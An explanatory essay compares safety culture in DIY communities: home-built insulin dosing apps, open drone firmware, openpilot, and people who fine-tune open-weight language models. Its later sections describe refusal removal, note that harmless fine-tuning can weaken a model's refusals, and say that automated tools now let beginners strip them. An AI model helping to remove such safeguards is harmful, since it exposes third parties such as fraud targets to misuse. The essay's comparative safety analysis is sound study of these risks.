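# Safety culture in communities that build and run their own safety-critical algorithms

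## The communities and the algorithms they run

Some software can injure people directly, because it doses a drug, steers a car or keeps an aircraft in the air. Companies that sell such software usually work within a quality system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, complaints and recalls that a regulator can inspect. But some safety-critical software is developed outside any such system by its users, who write it, or at least assemble, adjust and install it, and then trust their own bodies, cars and aircraft to it. The best-known examples are insulin dosing apps that people with diabetes build at home, open firmware for drones, and openpilot, a driver-assistance program for ordinary cars. People who download and retrain AI models form a newer and much looser group. They too run altered software that no manufacturer takes responsibility for, which raises the question of whether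 the older groups' safety habits would work for them.

### Home-built insulin systems

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with the condition replace insulin by injection or with a pump, and too much can kill them. Many also wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor under the skin that sends a reading to a phone or receiver every few minutes. For years, pumps and monitors did not exchange data, so wearers had to work out their insulin doses from the readings themselves.

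O'Donnell and Quigley (2026), in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, trace the home-built systems to frustration with that arrangement. Manufacturers locked the sensor readings into their own devices, so users wrote Nightscout, open-source software that sends the readings to the cloud, letting a parent check a child's glucose from elsewhere. In 2013 Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand, with others in the community, wrote a closed-loop program, which reads the glucose sensor and adjusts the pump without the user approving each change, and then published the code. Commercial equivalents were still years away, since a company can need over eight years and tens of millions of dollars to bring one to market, and the movement took the name #WeAreNotWaiting.

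The five main systems are now OpenAPS, AndroidAPS (AAPS), Loop, iAPS and Trio. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are related. OpenAPS first ran on small hobby computers. AAPS runs the OpenAPS algorithm on Android phones, and iAPS and Trio run it on iPhones. Loop is also an iPhone app but has its own algorithm. Trio is a fork of iAPS, meaning a separately maintained copy of its code with its own changes, and was created after the developers fell out over how to run the project.

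These projects make the software that decides how much insulin to deliver, but not the pump that delivers it. The AAPS documentation, which announced version 4.0.0 on 31 October 2026, tells users to pair the app only with an approved pump and sensor, never with a modified or self-built one. AAPS users have to compile the app themselves, but this usually doesn't involve programming. *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open Source AID Systems*, from ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, says that people follow step-by-step instructions and need no advanced coding skills. The smaller group who write the code typically have diabetes themselves or care for someone who does.

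Nobody knows how many people use these systems. OpenAPS had counted 3,262 users by March 2024, but that is a minimum because it includes only people who filled in a form. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* (Cleal, 2025) gives an estimate of more than 10,000 that has circulated for several years. O'Donnell and Quigley use that figure in one place and "tens of thousands" in another. The Facebook group for Loop had over 6,000 members in November 2018 and, according to Healio (2021), more than 22,000 by May 2021, though such groups also include people who are only curious or have stopped using the system. medwireNews relayed an older count of at least 9,000 people using Loop alone. Tens of thousands seems plausible today, but it is a guess.

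People still build their own closed loops even though companies now sell them, partly because commercial systems are available in only some countries and insurers do not always pay for them. Features are another reason. Lal and colleagues note that, as of January 2026, no regulator had cleared a commercial system to run without the user announcing meals, while systems with the OpenAPS algorithm already did this in daily life. Lewis co-wrote the paper, so it is partly an insider's view. The users are not representative of patients as a whole. In a study of 558 new Loop users that medwireNews described, 91% were white, and most were well educated and affluent.

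### The closed loop in one calculation

Clinics in the United States measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Suppose the sensor reads 220, the target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers this particular person's glucose by 40. The correction is

(220 − 100) ÷ 40 = 3 units.

The person may still have insulin at work from an earlier dose, however. Insulin under the skin takes hours to finish acting, and the part that has not yet acted is the insulin on board. If that comes to 1.8 units, the software subtracts it:

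3 − 1.8 = 1.2 units.

The subtraction matters more for a machine than for a person with a syringe, because a sensor typically reports every five minutes. If a program did not account for its earlier doses, it would order another 3 units at each reading, since glucose would have barely moved. Real systems use the same core calculation, but they also forecast the glucose curve, allow for food, and deliver insulin by raising or lowering the pump's steady background flow or by adding very small extra doses.

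Now suppose that the sensor is wrong and the true glucose is 110. The correct calculation is (110 − 100) ÷ 40 = 0.25 units, minus 1.8, which gives −1.55. The negative result means that the person already has too much insulin. With no food coming in, the 1.8 units on board will lower glucose by 72, from 110 to 38. One of the trials that Lal and colleagues review counted anything under 54 as hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose. The safe response is to cut the background flow of insulin and eat some sugar. Instead, the software uses the false reading of 220 and adds 1.2 units, enough to lower glucose by another 48. The arithmetic would put glucose at −10, which is impossible, and the straight-line estimate breaks down well before that point. But the error is large enough that, without sugar or help, this person could lose consciousness.

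The code in this example had no bug and did what its developers intended, but it was working from an inaccurate sensor reading. *Automating Health* (Brantly, 2023) lists conditions under which the sensor maker Dexcom warns of inaccurate readings: the first 24 hours of a new sensor, glucose that is rising or falling fast, and pressure on the sensor, such as from sleeping on it. All of these are ordinary for someone who wears a sensor.

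### Open drone firmware

A flight controller is a small computer that keeps an aircraft steady and steers it as directed by the pilot or a stored route. A four-rotor drone cannot stay level without one. Gyroscopes measure how fast the drone is turning, accelerometers help to show which way is down, and the controller combines the two into an estimate of the drone's attitude. It compares that estimate with the attitude the pilot wants and changes the speed of each motor to reduce the difference. If the drone tips to the right, the right-hand motors speed up and the left-hand ones slow down. The controller repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times a second. Slower outer loops hold height and position or follow a route, and failsafes respond to problems, for example by flying the drone home when the radio link drops. The firmware is the program that does all this, and the owner can replace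 it.

ArduPilot's developers opened their first public code repository in 2009. The name comes from Arduino, the hobby electronics platform for which they designed the original boards. The same firmware now steers planes, helicopters, boats, rovers and submarines. Hobbyists are the largest group of users, according to ArduPilot, but companies also use the firmware to inspect power lines, spray crops and carry cargo. Many of its developers are professional engineers.

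The ArduPilot project puts its reach at over 1,000,000 vehicles. *Uplink to ArduPilot* (2020), a software architecture study from DESOSA, already quoted over a million installs in March 2020, so the project's figure is best read as a rough, dated estimate.

The other two projects are PX4 and Betaflight. PX4 began at ETH Zurich, and researchers and drone manufacturers use it heavily, partly because its licence lets a company keep its changes private. Betaflight is for people who race small quadcopters or fly acrobatics using video goggles, and its developers prioritise quick response over autonomous missions. Anyone can load any of the three without registering, so there is no full count of users.

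People pass over commercial autopilots for practical reasons. The ArduPilot project cites its lack of licence fees, independence from any single supplier, choice of dozens of circuit boards, and support for unusual airframes that no commercial autopilot covers. It also gives users full access to settings and flight logs, which a closed product may hide.

### openpilot

Comma.ai, which the hacker George Hotz founded in 2015, sells a $999 device that sticks to the windscreen, plugs into the car's electronic network and runs the open-source program openpilot. The program uses cameras to track the road, reads the car's speed and steering angle, and sends commands through the car's own controllers. How much it controls depends on the car model, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). It handles both steering and speed in some cars, but in others it only keeps the car centred in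 its lane while the factory cruise control does the braking. The driver has to supervise throughout.

Comma.ai's buyers want better driver assistance without replacing the cars they own. Some factory systems intervene only when the car nears a lane line, so it wanders from side to side, and some disengage on fast bends.

openpilot is less of a grassroots effort than the insulin apps. A company with a product to sell runs the upstream project, meaning the original code that others modify, and volunteers contribute to it. Even so, the *comma four*, the current device, ships without any software capable of controlling a car. The owner installs that separately and can choose openpilot or one of many community forks. Hotz counted 73 drivers when Fortune (2017) profiled him. By September 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, was estimating about 30,000 devices, a figure Lambert (2026),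 in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, took from the agency's new investigation.

### People who fine-tune open-weight models

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together determine which word the model produces next. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. This is less open than open source as the insulin projects use the term. Anyone who reads AAPS's code can find the lines that limit a dose, but no single line in a weight file makes a model decline a request, because that behaviour is spread over millions or billions of numbers. The developer also often keeps the training data private.

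Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data to change what it does. Whoever is doing it collects examples of the behaviour they want, perhaps a few thousand questions with good answers. The training program has the model predict each answer, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many adjustments, the model takes on the examples' tone, format or specialist skill. Adjusting every weight takes more computing power than most hobbyists have, so a common shortcut leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, a typical correction consists of two narrow blocks totalling 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. Many people can train that on a single graphics card, and the resulting file is small enough to share easily. The same weights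 serve many tasks, though, so a change aimed at one behaviour can disturb another. Some people deliberately alter a model so that it stops declining harmful requests, a practice known as refusal removal.

The people who modify and run their own language models include researchers, small companies and hobbyists who want, for example, a model that writes better fiction or handles a neglected language. Commercial chatbots were already available, so impatience explains less here than it does in diabetes. The usual motives are privacy, since the model runs on the owner's machine, lower running costs, and independence from a vendor who may change or retire the model or forbid the intended use. The size of the group is unknown because the websites that host modified models count files and downloads, not people. "Community" may not be the right word for all of them, since someone can fine-tune a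 model alone and upload it without ever speaking to anyone.

### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group on nuclear safety used it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The history of the accident shows why the group wanted such a term. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had reactors of the same family as Chernobyl's, saw that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. News of the problem spread, but nobody fixed it before the accident.

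The psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into four parts in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In a reporting culture, people tell others about their mistakes and near misses. They will do so only in a just culture, which punishes recklessness but not honest error. A flexible culture lets decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and a learning culture acts on what people report.

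Both accounts assume an employer, with managers who can set priorities and discipline people. The groups described here have neither, so for them safety culture has to mean simply the shared habits by which a group notices, reports and reduces danger, whether or not a rule requires it. Parts of Reason's list still apply easily. O'Donnell and Quigley describe an insulin community in which authority shifts with the task and people who experiment on themselves commonly report the results to everyone else, which is close to Reason's flexible and learning cultures. O'Donnell belongs to that community, so the account is a sympathetic one. Reason's just culture is harder to apply, because it is not obvious what volunteers can do about a reckless member who can copy the code and leave.

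### Three questions to ask of each practice

A habit that works for insulin may fail for a language model, and three questions help to show where.

Who gets hurt by a fault depends on the system. With a home-built closed loop, it is nearly always the person wearing the pump, who usually also built the app and has every reason to be careful. Children are the exception, and the youngest new Loop user in the study of 558 was one year old. A drone has nobody aboard, so any injury falls on someone nearby, often a stranger. This is third-party harm, or injury to people who neither built nor chose to use the system. A car can injure both its occupants and people outside it. NHTSA's investigation covers five crashes with three deaths and eleven injuries, and has not yet established what part openpilot played. In one of them, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota with an openpilot fork hit an empty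 police car that had stopped in the road with its lights on. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that the two people who died were sitting in the back seat. A modified AI model may harm someone who has never heard of it, such as the target of a fraud. The user may also intend the harm, which is almost never true of an insulin overdose.

The algorithms differ in how soon a fault shows. A badly tuned drone can crash within seconds of take-off. An insulin error shows within minutes or hours, and the sensor that feeds the loop can reveal it if the sensor works and somebody is watching. Brantly recounts how a commercial monitoring service went down one night in 2019, and parents who relied on its alarms found their ten-year-old son in distress from low glucose the next morning. Driver assistance can hide a fault for much longer. A car may follow its lane perfectly for thousands of miles before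 it meets a stationary vehicle, so a fault that 73 drivers would never have run into can kill people once there are 30,000 devices. Someone who modifies a model may never see the fault, because the damage happens elsewhere and there may be nothing to link it to a particular file.

The communities differ in how easily a released version can be withdrawn or updated. The AAPS documentation warns users to expect two or three required updates a year, and old versions reach an end of life. Drone firmware generally stays on the aircraft until the owner replaces it. A comma device has a mobile data connection, so fixes can reach it quickly, but a fix to openpilot reaches a fork's users only when the fork's maintainer adopts it. With open weights, the developer can take down the download page, but copies already saved will keep working offline.

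## Self-building, staged unlocking and hard limits

Anyone can copy open-source code, so the developers of these projects have little control over who uses it. They can influence how much effort it takes to start, what a beginner can do with the program, and which actions it blocks for everyone. The insulin projects make people compile the app, and AAPS then unlocks its functions over several weeks and caps doses throughout. Drone firmware and openpilot require much less of newcomers and rely more on software limits.

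### Why users compile the app themselves

Neither AAPS nor Loop is available as a finished app, so users have to build the app from the published source code and install it on their own phones. AAPS's *FAQ for loopers* gives a legal reason: software that controls an insulin pump counts as a medical device in Europe and needs regulatory approval, and the ban on distributing unapproved devices applies even to free copies. On the project's reading of the law, people can use the app only if they build it themselves. AAPS's *Browser build* adds that users must not give their finished copy to anyone else.

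The volunteers behind Loop give much the same reason. LoopDocs' *Loop FAQs* says that putting the app in Apple's store would mean distributing a medical device, and "we are not distributors". The volunteers do let one adult build the app for everyone in a family who needs it, including children. They advise against borrowing an Apple developer account from anyone outside the family, because an iPhone runs a home-built app only while the account is valid. If a friend lets the account lapse, Loop immediately stops opening. Some companies will build the app as a service. The volunteers do not link to these companies in LoopDocs, and say they do not know whether such a builder would be legally responsible if something went wrong.

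The AAPS developers also give an educational reason for having every user build the system: "so that they thoroughly understand how it works".

### What building teaches

The educational reason was always a little optimistic, and browser builds have made it harder to defend. Building AAPS used to require installing Android Studio, a professional programming tool, on a computer. AAPS estimates that this takes an inexperienced person half a day to a full day with help from the community. AAPS's *Release notes* list a browser build in version 3.3.2.1, from August 2025. A setup page now guides the user through creating a private workspace on GitHub, a website for storing code, and GitHub's computers compile the app. The user needs only an Android phone and doesn't have to install anything extra. AAPS recommends building in a browser and describes Android Studio as mostly a tool for developers.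 Loop also has a browser build.

Even with the older method, not everyone understood what they were building. Cleal analysed written accounts from 383 adults in 29 countries, who answered a survey in 2018 and 2019. One said that building the system had given them a great understanding of it and eased their fears. Another had no idea what the programming tool was doing and hoped that the screen would keep matching the tutorial. Cleal did not report how common each experience was. About three-quarters of the respondents had a degree, so they were probably better placed than most people to learn from building the system. If some of them got through the harder build without understanding it, people who need only a few taps in a browser are unlikely to learn more.

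Other people have used AAPS without building it. In the Polish study *Safety and glycemic outcomes of do-it-yourself AndroidAPS*, adult patients received the app on locked phones. Staff trained them over three weeks and then monitored them remotely for another twelve. Only 12 people took part, and none had severe hypoglycaemia while using the app, according to *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use*. The CREATE trial in New Zealand gave participants a modified version of AAPS and round-the-clock support from staff. Burnside, Haitana and colleagues (2023) spoke to ten of the participants, half of them children, for *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*. These participants found the system easy to use and could manage technical problems with professional help.

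Both studies suggest that someone can run a closed loop without compiling code if somebody trains them, though neither compared people who had built the app with people who had not. Compiling is therefore probably not what keeps home builders safe, but it may help indirectly. A person who has to build the app has a reason to read the instructions and join the user groups, and will know how to install the next update. The LoopDocs volunteers say that non-technical people often do better at building, because they read slowly while technical people skim. Having to build the app also shuts out people who would benefit from a closed loop but lack the time or confidence.

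### Peer mentors

Home builders have no hospital staff on call, and other users do most of the teaching. AAPS's *Where can I get help?* directs people to read the documentation first, then search the Facebook group and post there, and only then try the Discord server. Volunteers provide all of this help. Most of the developers live in Europe, so a question asked at the weekend may go unanswered for hours.

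AAPS sets its new users an exam, and its mentors require anyone who is stuck to post a screenshot of the question and explain why they chose or rejected each option. The mentors then give hints, but the user has to find the answer. This probably teaches more than the build does, because a mentor can see the beginner's reasoning and correct misunderstandings that would go unnoticed if the beginner only read a manual.

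Some of the help is in person. *Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Children and Adolescents and Their Caregivers* describes a British parent who gatecrashed a pub meet-up to question an experienced user. The parent later flew to London with their son for another meet-up, where the same man had offered them an old transmitter, the last part they needed. A 62-year-old woman in Cleal's survey found the technology "almost impossibly difficult" and relied heavily on personal help from other users.

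The quality of the advice is harder to judge. *Why #WeAreNotWaiting* argues that open forums limit misinformation because other members challenge it. That is plausible for a busy group in the daytime, but less so for a private message or a late-night question. One adult whom Burnside and colleagues interviewed did not want to depend on strangers whose background and training were unknown. Doctors cannot always help instead. A German woman told Cleal's team that her two diabetologists were enthusiastic about her glucose levels but could not support her for legal reasons.

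### The AndroidAPS objectives

A newly built copy of AAPS will not run a closed loop. AAPS's *Completing the Objectives* sets out eleven tasks that users must complete in order, and the app unlocks its riskier functions in stages as they progress. The developers designed the sequence around mistakes they had seen beginners make, often from being too eager to start.

In objective 1, the user connects the sensor, the pump and a service that records the data. They can choose a virtual pump, a simulation that delivers no insulin, and carry on treating their diabetes as before. Objective 2 is a set of drills. In one, the user pretends to take a shower, which means telling the app that the pump is disconnected for an hour and then reconnecting it. If someone forgot to do this in real life, the app would count insulin that had never reached the body.

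Objective 3 is a multiple-choice exam. A question may have more than one right answer, and a wrong answer locks that question for 60 minutes. When it reopens, the options may be in a different order. If one or more of four options could be correct, there are 15 possible combinations, so an unlucky guesser could spend 14 hours locked out of a single question. The project's timetable allows up to two weeks for the exam.

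Objective 4 starts the open loop, in which the app suggests changes to the pump's background rate and the user decides whether to make them. Users have to carry out at least 20 of these changes over at least seven days. The timetable allows another week for objective 5, in which they study how the app arrives at its suggestions and set a maximum background rate. Anyone still using the virtual pump has to switch to a real one before moving on.

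In objective 6, the software starts adjusting insulin for the first time, but almost only to reduce it. The app sets its limit for insulin on board to zero for at least five days. It can cut the background flow when glucose is falling, a mode called low-glucose suspension. An expired version of AAPS also reverts to this mode. When glucose is rising, the app cannot exceed the normal background rate except to replace insulin it recently withheld, so the user still has to correct high glucose by hand. If the user's settings are too aggressive, the app will keep suspending insulin, and the user can fix the settings before the software can give extra insulin.

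Full closed-loop control begins in objective 7, where the user gradually raises the limit on insulin on board over at least a day. Objective 8 adds a function that adjusts for changes in the user's sensitivity to insulin, and takes at least another week. The project estimates about six weeks for basic closed looping, which matches the 41-day total of two weeks for the exam, seven days each for objectives 4 and 5, five days of suspension, one day of closed loop and a final week. A fast learner could get there sooner. The week for objective 5 is an estimate, so only 12 days of waiting are compulsory before the closed loop.

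The advanced functions take much longer to unlock. Objective 9 allows small automatic doses. Objective 10 lets users write rules, such as a lower glucose target before breakfast on weekdays, and objective 11 adds an estimate of insulin sensitivity that varies more. Each requires a 28-day wait, so completing all the objectives takes about four months, or longer for many people.

Going slowly also matters medically, because rapid improvement after a long period of high glucose can damage the eyes and nerves. AAPS cites a study of 76 patients in which a three-point fall within six months in HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous months, was associated with a 3.8-fold risk of worsening eye disease. It advises people with long-term high glucose to agree a timetable with their clinic and begin with a higher target.

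A determined user can get around all of this. Users can restore their progress on a new phone from a backup file, and a friend's file would presumably work too. Unfinished development versions of AAPS keep the closed loop off until the user puts a file with a particular name on the phone, and AAPS provides instructions for doing so. This step is very easy, but nobody does it by accident. Loop has no timed course like the one in AAPS. Comparing beginners on the two apps could help to show whether staged unlocking prevents injuries, although their pumps, phones and algorithms also differ.

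### Hard limits on insulin

The limits on dosing remain after a user finishes the objectives. The user sets a maximum for insulin on board, and the app stops adding insulin once the total reaches it. The suggested starting value in AAPS is the size of an average meal dose plus three times the highest hourly background rate. For someone who takes 5 units with a meal and has a highest rate of 1 unit an hour, that gives 8 units. A hard limit in the code caps this personal setting, and its value depends on the patient type the user has selected.

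The documentation gives two sets of hard limits for the same algorithm, one in the running text and a higher one in a summary table. The lower figures may be left over from an earlier version, but the only way to find out is to check the source code.

| Patient type | Insulin on board, running text (units) | Insulin on board, summary table (units) | Largest single dose (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
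| Child | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Teenager | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Adult | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Pregnant | 40 | 70 | 60 |

Suppose that the higher figures are right and a parent tries to set a child's maximum at 10 units. The hard limit keeps it at 7. After a large meal, the child has 6.9 units on board, glucose is still rising, and the app calculates that 1.2 more units are needed. It never gives an automatic dose larger than the smallest of three amounts:

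- background insulin for the next 30 minutes: 0.3 units, if the child's rate is 0.6 units an hour
- half of the insulin needed: 0.6 units
- the room left under the maximum: 7 − 6.9 = 0.1 units

The child gets 0.1 units. With a maximum of 10, the dose would have been 0.3 units, and the app could have added more at later readings until the total reached 10. If one unit lowers this child's glucose by 80 mg/dL, the 3 units between the two maximums would lower it by 240 mg/dL.

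The limits do less for the person in the earlier example, whose sensor read 220 when their true glucose was 110. They had 1.8 units on board, and another 1.2 would bring the total to only 3, far below either adult limit. The rule about single doses would at least slow the mistake. With a background rate of 1 unit an hour, the app would give 0.5 units at the first reading, then 0.35, half of what remained, and then about 0.18. It would deliver just over 1 unit in ten minutes instead of 1.2 units at once. That leaves a little time for the sensor to recover or for someone to notice. The developers also restrict some dosing functions to sensors they consider reliable. For instance, they exclude the original FreeStyle Libre from certain automatic doses because it might keep repeating old data after a failure.

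The hard limits can stop a runaway dose or a typing error, but a moderate overdose can still fall within them. They also depend on the user's honesty, because an adult can select a patient type with a higher limit, and anyone who compiles the code can change the numbers. Few people have a reason to do either, because it would remove protection from themselves or their own child.

### Pre-arm checks and failsafes on drones

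ArduPilot inspects the aircraft before every flight instead of requiring an exam or a waiting period. The inspection is the same for novices and experts. Pilots must arm the aircraft before the motors can start. When they try, the firmware checks, among other things, whether the sensors are calibrated and agree with each other, whether the battery voltage is high enough, and whether there is a good satellite position if the flight mode needs one. If a check fails, the motors stay off and the ground station shows the pilot why.

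These pre-arm checks take seconds, while the AAPS objectives take weeks. The checks can detect an uncalibrated compass, but not whether the pilot knows what to do when the wind picks up. The owner can also switch off individual checks in the settings, without touching the code. That is sometimes reasonable, as when someone flies indoors without satellite reception, but an owner out in a field may also be tempted to do it just to get rid of an error message.

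Failsafes take over once the drone is in the air. If a copter loses its radio link and cannot determine its position, it lands instead of flying home. The owner can choose whether it flies home or lands when the battery runs low. If the copter leans more than 30 degrees from its target angle for about two seconds, the firmware can treat this as a crash and stop the motors, so that the propellers do not keep spinning near people. However, failsafes depend on suitable settings. By default, the copter climbs to at least 15 metres before flying home, which will not clear a tall tree on the way.

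### openpilot's separate safety layer

According to its *Safety* page, comma.ai designed openpilot around two safety requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The company follows international standards for the second requirement, and says that even at maximum steering effort the car must take at least 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

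Moving one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds takes a constant acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, or a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so at the limit it would reach the line in just over 0.8 seconds. A driver watching the road with hands near the wheel has a fair chance of correcting the steering in time, but one looking at a phone does not. Because the limit depends on an attentive driver, openpilot also uses a camera to check whether the driver is distracted.

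A separate processor called the panda, which sits between openpilot and the car's network, enforces both requirements. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, from comma.ai's blog, explains that the panda keeps a record of whether openpilot may control the car. Switching on cruise control gives permission, and pressing the brake always withdraws it. Without permission, the panda blocks openpilot's control commands. While openpilot is engaged, the panda also limits what the commands can do. It checks only the command itself, regardless of why openpilot sent it.

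This makes the protection easier to keep intact when people modify the rest. Someone can replace the neural network that reads the road, change how the car takes bends or redesign the screen, and the same limits will still apply to any faulty commands that result. The safety code is also small enough to read and test separately, and anyone can compare it with the original to see whether it has changed. If the limits were spread through the steering program, any improvement to the steering could weaken them without the person making the change noticing. Comma.ai tells its users to experiment freely with the models and tuning but to leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. It also has rules for forks that change the safety code.

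Driver monitoring has less of this protection. According to the blog post, it sits in an ordinary program file outside the panda, so it depends more on modifiers leaving it alone. Another weakness is that the panda can only block commands. The blog post argues that doing nothing is always a safe option in a system that the driver supervises, but that holds only if the driver really is supervising. If a car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, there is no command to block. The crash into the parked police car in Louisiana would be an example, if investigators find that the software never tried to brake.

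In home-built insulin systems, the pump provides a similar kind of separation. AAPS users are told to set the maximum background rate in the pump as well as in the app, so both limits would have to fail before the pump delivered an excessive rate. When a pump loses contact with Loop, it finishes any temporary rate within 30 minutes and returns to the background programme the user set. AAPS's dose limits are less separate because they are part of the app that people compile, but a programmer can still leave them unchanged.

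### Refusals in open-weight models

An open-weight model has no equivalent of the panda. Its refusals depend on the same weights that a user changes by fine-tuning it on, say, recipes or legal letters. Researchers have found that even harmless training data can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. The user may never notice, because the model still writes recipes well and they have no reason to ask it for anything dangerous.

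A company that runs a model on its own servers can put a separate layer around it, such as a program that screens requests and answers. Fine-tuning the model does not change that program, just as installing a new steering model does not change the panda. The screening program is not part of the weights, but a developer can publish one alongside an open-weight model, and a careful user can run it. This would help if fine-tuning accidentally damaged the model's refusals, but it would not stop a user who wants the refusals gone, because whoever runs the model also decides whether to run the screen. Drivers and people with diabetes can also remove their safety limits, but they would be among the first to get hurt.

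People also don't have to show that they understand a model before downloading it, though some developers ask them to accept a licence or leave their contact details. An exam like the one in AAPS might help a small company fine-tune a model without breaking it. It would not stop a fraudster, who could learn the answers or get the file from somebody who had already passed.

Removing a model's refusals used to require some programming skill and an understanding of how the model works. Automated software now lets a beginner do the whole job in an evening, and many people simply download a copy that someone else has altered. The browser build also made AAPS easier to start, and a person can compile it on a phone in an evening. But unlike someone with an altered model, who can use it straight away, that person still has to pass the exam, wait through the open loop and stay within the dose limits.

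## Informal testing and what formal trials later found

An exam and a dose limit can protect users from their own mistakes, but a mistake in the code reaches everyone who installs the new version. A manufacturer would look for such mistakes with a written test plan and, for an insulin system, usually a clinical trial. The drone and insulin projects rely on automated tests and on volunteers who run unfinished versions. Researchers later tested the insulin apps in formal studies, which give some idea of how well the informal testing worked. For drone firmware, there are only studies of its bugs, and for fine-tuned models there is even less evidence.

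### How a change gets into drone firmware

After each commit, or saved change, to ArduPilot's code, a program called the AutoTester runs the new code on simulated vehicles. According to ArduPilot's *Release Procedures*, it highlights only the problems that someone has set it up to detect. Developers and a few alpha testers also occasionally fly the newest code on real aircraft, especially after a new feature is added.

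For a major release, such as the step from version 4.6 to 4.7, the developers create a separate branch of the code. New features still go into the main line, and the release manager copies only selected changes into the branch. Other developers approve these changes before the beta is released. Any owner can then install the beta through a link in Mission Planner, a program for setting up the aircraft. Testers report problems on the forum, and the release manager keeps them in one public list and finds people to fix them.

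Beta testing lasts weeks or months. The developers normally issue a stable release only after two weeks without an unexplained crash. They make the final decision on their weekly call, usually after reviewing the outstanding issues.

Only unexplained crashes hold up a release. Test pilots hit trees and break propellers, and if the flight log shows that this caused a crash, the release can go ahead. If nobody can explain a crash, the developers have to assume that the firmware may be at fault. This is a sensible default, but it depends on pilots sending in their logs. The rule also specifies a number of days rather than flights, so two rainy weeks with little flying would satisfy it as well as two busy ones.

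PX4's *Release Process* describes more formal steps. A dedicated test team first flies alpha versions on a core set of aircraft, following written test cards. Every card has to pass without a serious failure before the beta goes to the wider community, whose members try it on their own hardware and on longer flights. The maintainers then freeze the code for a release candidate. After that, even a fix for a critical fault needs a vote, because a late fix can introduce a new fault. Finally, the core maintainers vote on whether to publish. They aim for a release about every six months.

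### Insulin developers test on themselves

The insulin apps also have a stable branch for ordinary users and a development branch for unfinished work. Other developers can read a proposed change line by line and ask for corrections before anyone merges it. The people who wrote it then typically run it on themselves or the person they care for, and can start the same day.

Some changes stay in this phase for a long time. Loop originally worked only with certain old Medtronic pumps. Its developers added support for the Omnipod, a small pump that sticks to the skin, in April 2019, after months of internal testing, according to *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021). Others move much faster. In *Open Source Artificial Pancreas Systems are safe and effective when supported in-clinic*, a draft from a Vancouver diabetes clinic,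 Samuel, Khan and colleagues report that the OpenAPS community was changing its newer algorithm daily. They rightly count it as an advantage that developers can get feedback from hundreds of users within days, but a bad change could reach those users just as quickly.

Logs make self-testing useful. The app records every glucose reading, calculation and command to the pump. Suppose a new version fails to count a 1-unit dose as insulin on board. The tester's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 100, and one unit lowers glucose by 40. The correct dose is (180 − 100) ÷ 40 − 1 = 1 unit, but the faulty version orders 2. Over the next few hours, glucose falls toward 60 instead of 100. The tester gets an alarm, eats some sugar and opens the log. It shows a delivered dose of 1 unit and, five minutes later, a calculation with no insulin on board, so a developer could find the cause that afternoon.

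### What a small group of testers misses

That fault would be easy to catch because it would affect everyone who took a dose. But suppose a fault appears only once in 10,000 days of use, perhaps when the phone's clock changes while the pump is reconnecting. If fifty testers ran the new version for two weeks, they would accumulate 700 days of use and have about a 7% chance of seeing the fault. After release to 10,000 people, it would occur about once a day. A rare fault could also go unnoticed during ArduPilot's two weeks without an unexplained crash.

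Testers also differ from many later users. They tend to be adults who know the system well and notice when it behaves oddly. A toddler who needs tiny doses, a pregnant woman whose insulin needs change from week to week, or a teenager who ignores alarms may expose faults that the testers never see.

Informal testing can also miss many combinations of hardware. Ten phone models, five pumps and five sensors make 250 combinations, so fifty testers with one set of devices each could cover at most a fifth of them. Other users will be the first to try the rest. *Long-term improvements in glycemia and user-reported outcomes*, a British audit by Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues, reports that one user stopped using the system because interference from an app had wrongly increased insulin delivery. The error did not lead to severe hypoglycaemia or a hospital visit.

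### The CREATE trial

The strongest evidence comes from CREATE, the New Zealand trial in which staff gave participants a modified version of AAPS. McDermid, in *OpenAPS closed-loop algorithm improves glucose control in formal trial*, calls it the first direct randomised comparison of an open-source system with an approved technology. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial randomly assigned 44 people to the open-source system and 53 to a pump and a glucose sensor without automation. Participants were aged 7 to 70, and everyone knew who was using which system. The main outcome was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, over the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

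Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more in range each day for the open-source group. Children gained about as much as adults. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (blood sugar so low that the person needs someone else's help) or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body runs short of insulin). Two people in the open-source group withdrew because of connection problems.

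The comparison group then switched to the open-source system, and most participants changed to a different pump. After 48 weeks in total, there had still been no severe events, and glucose control was similar with both pumps.

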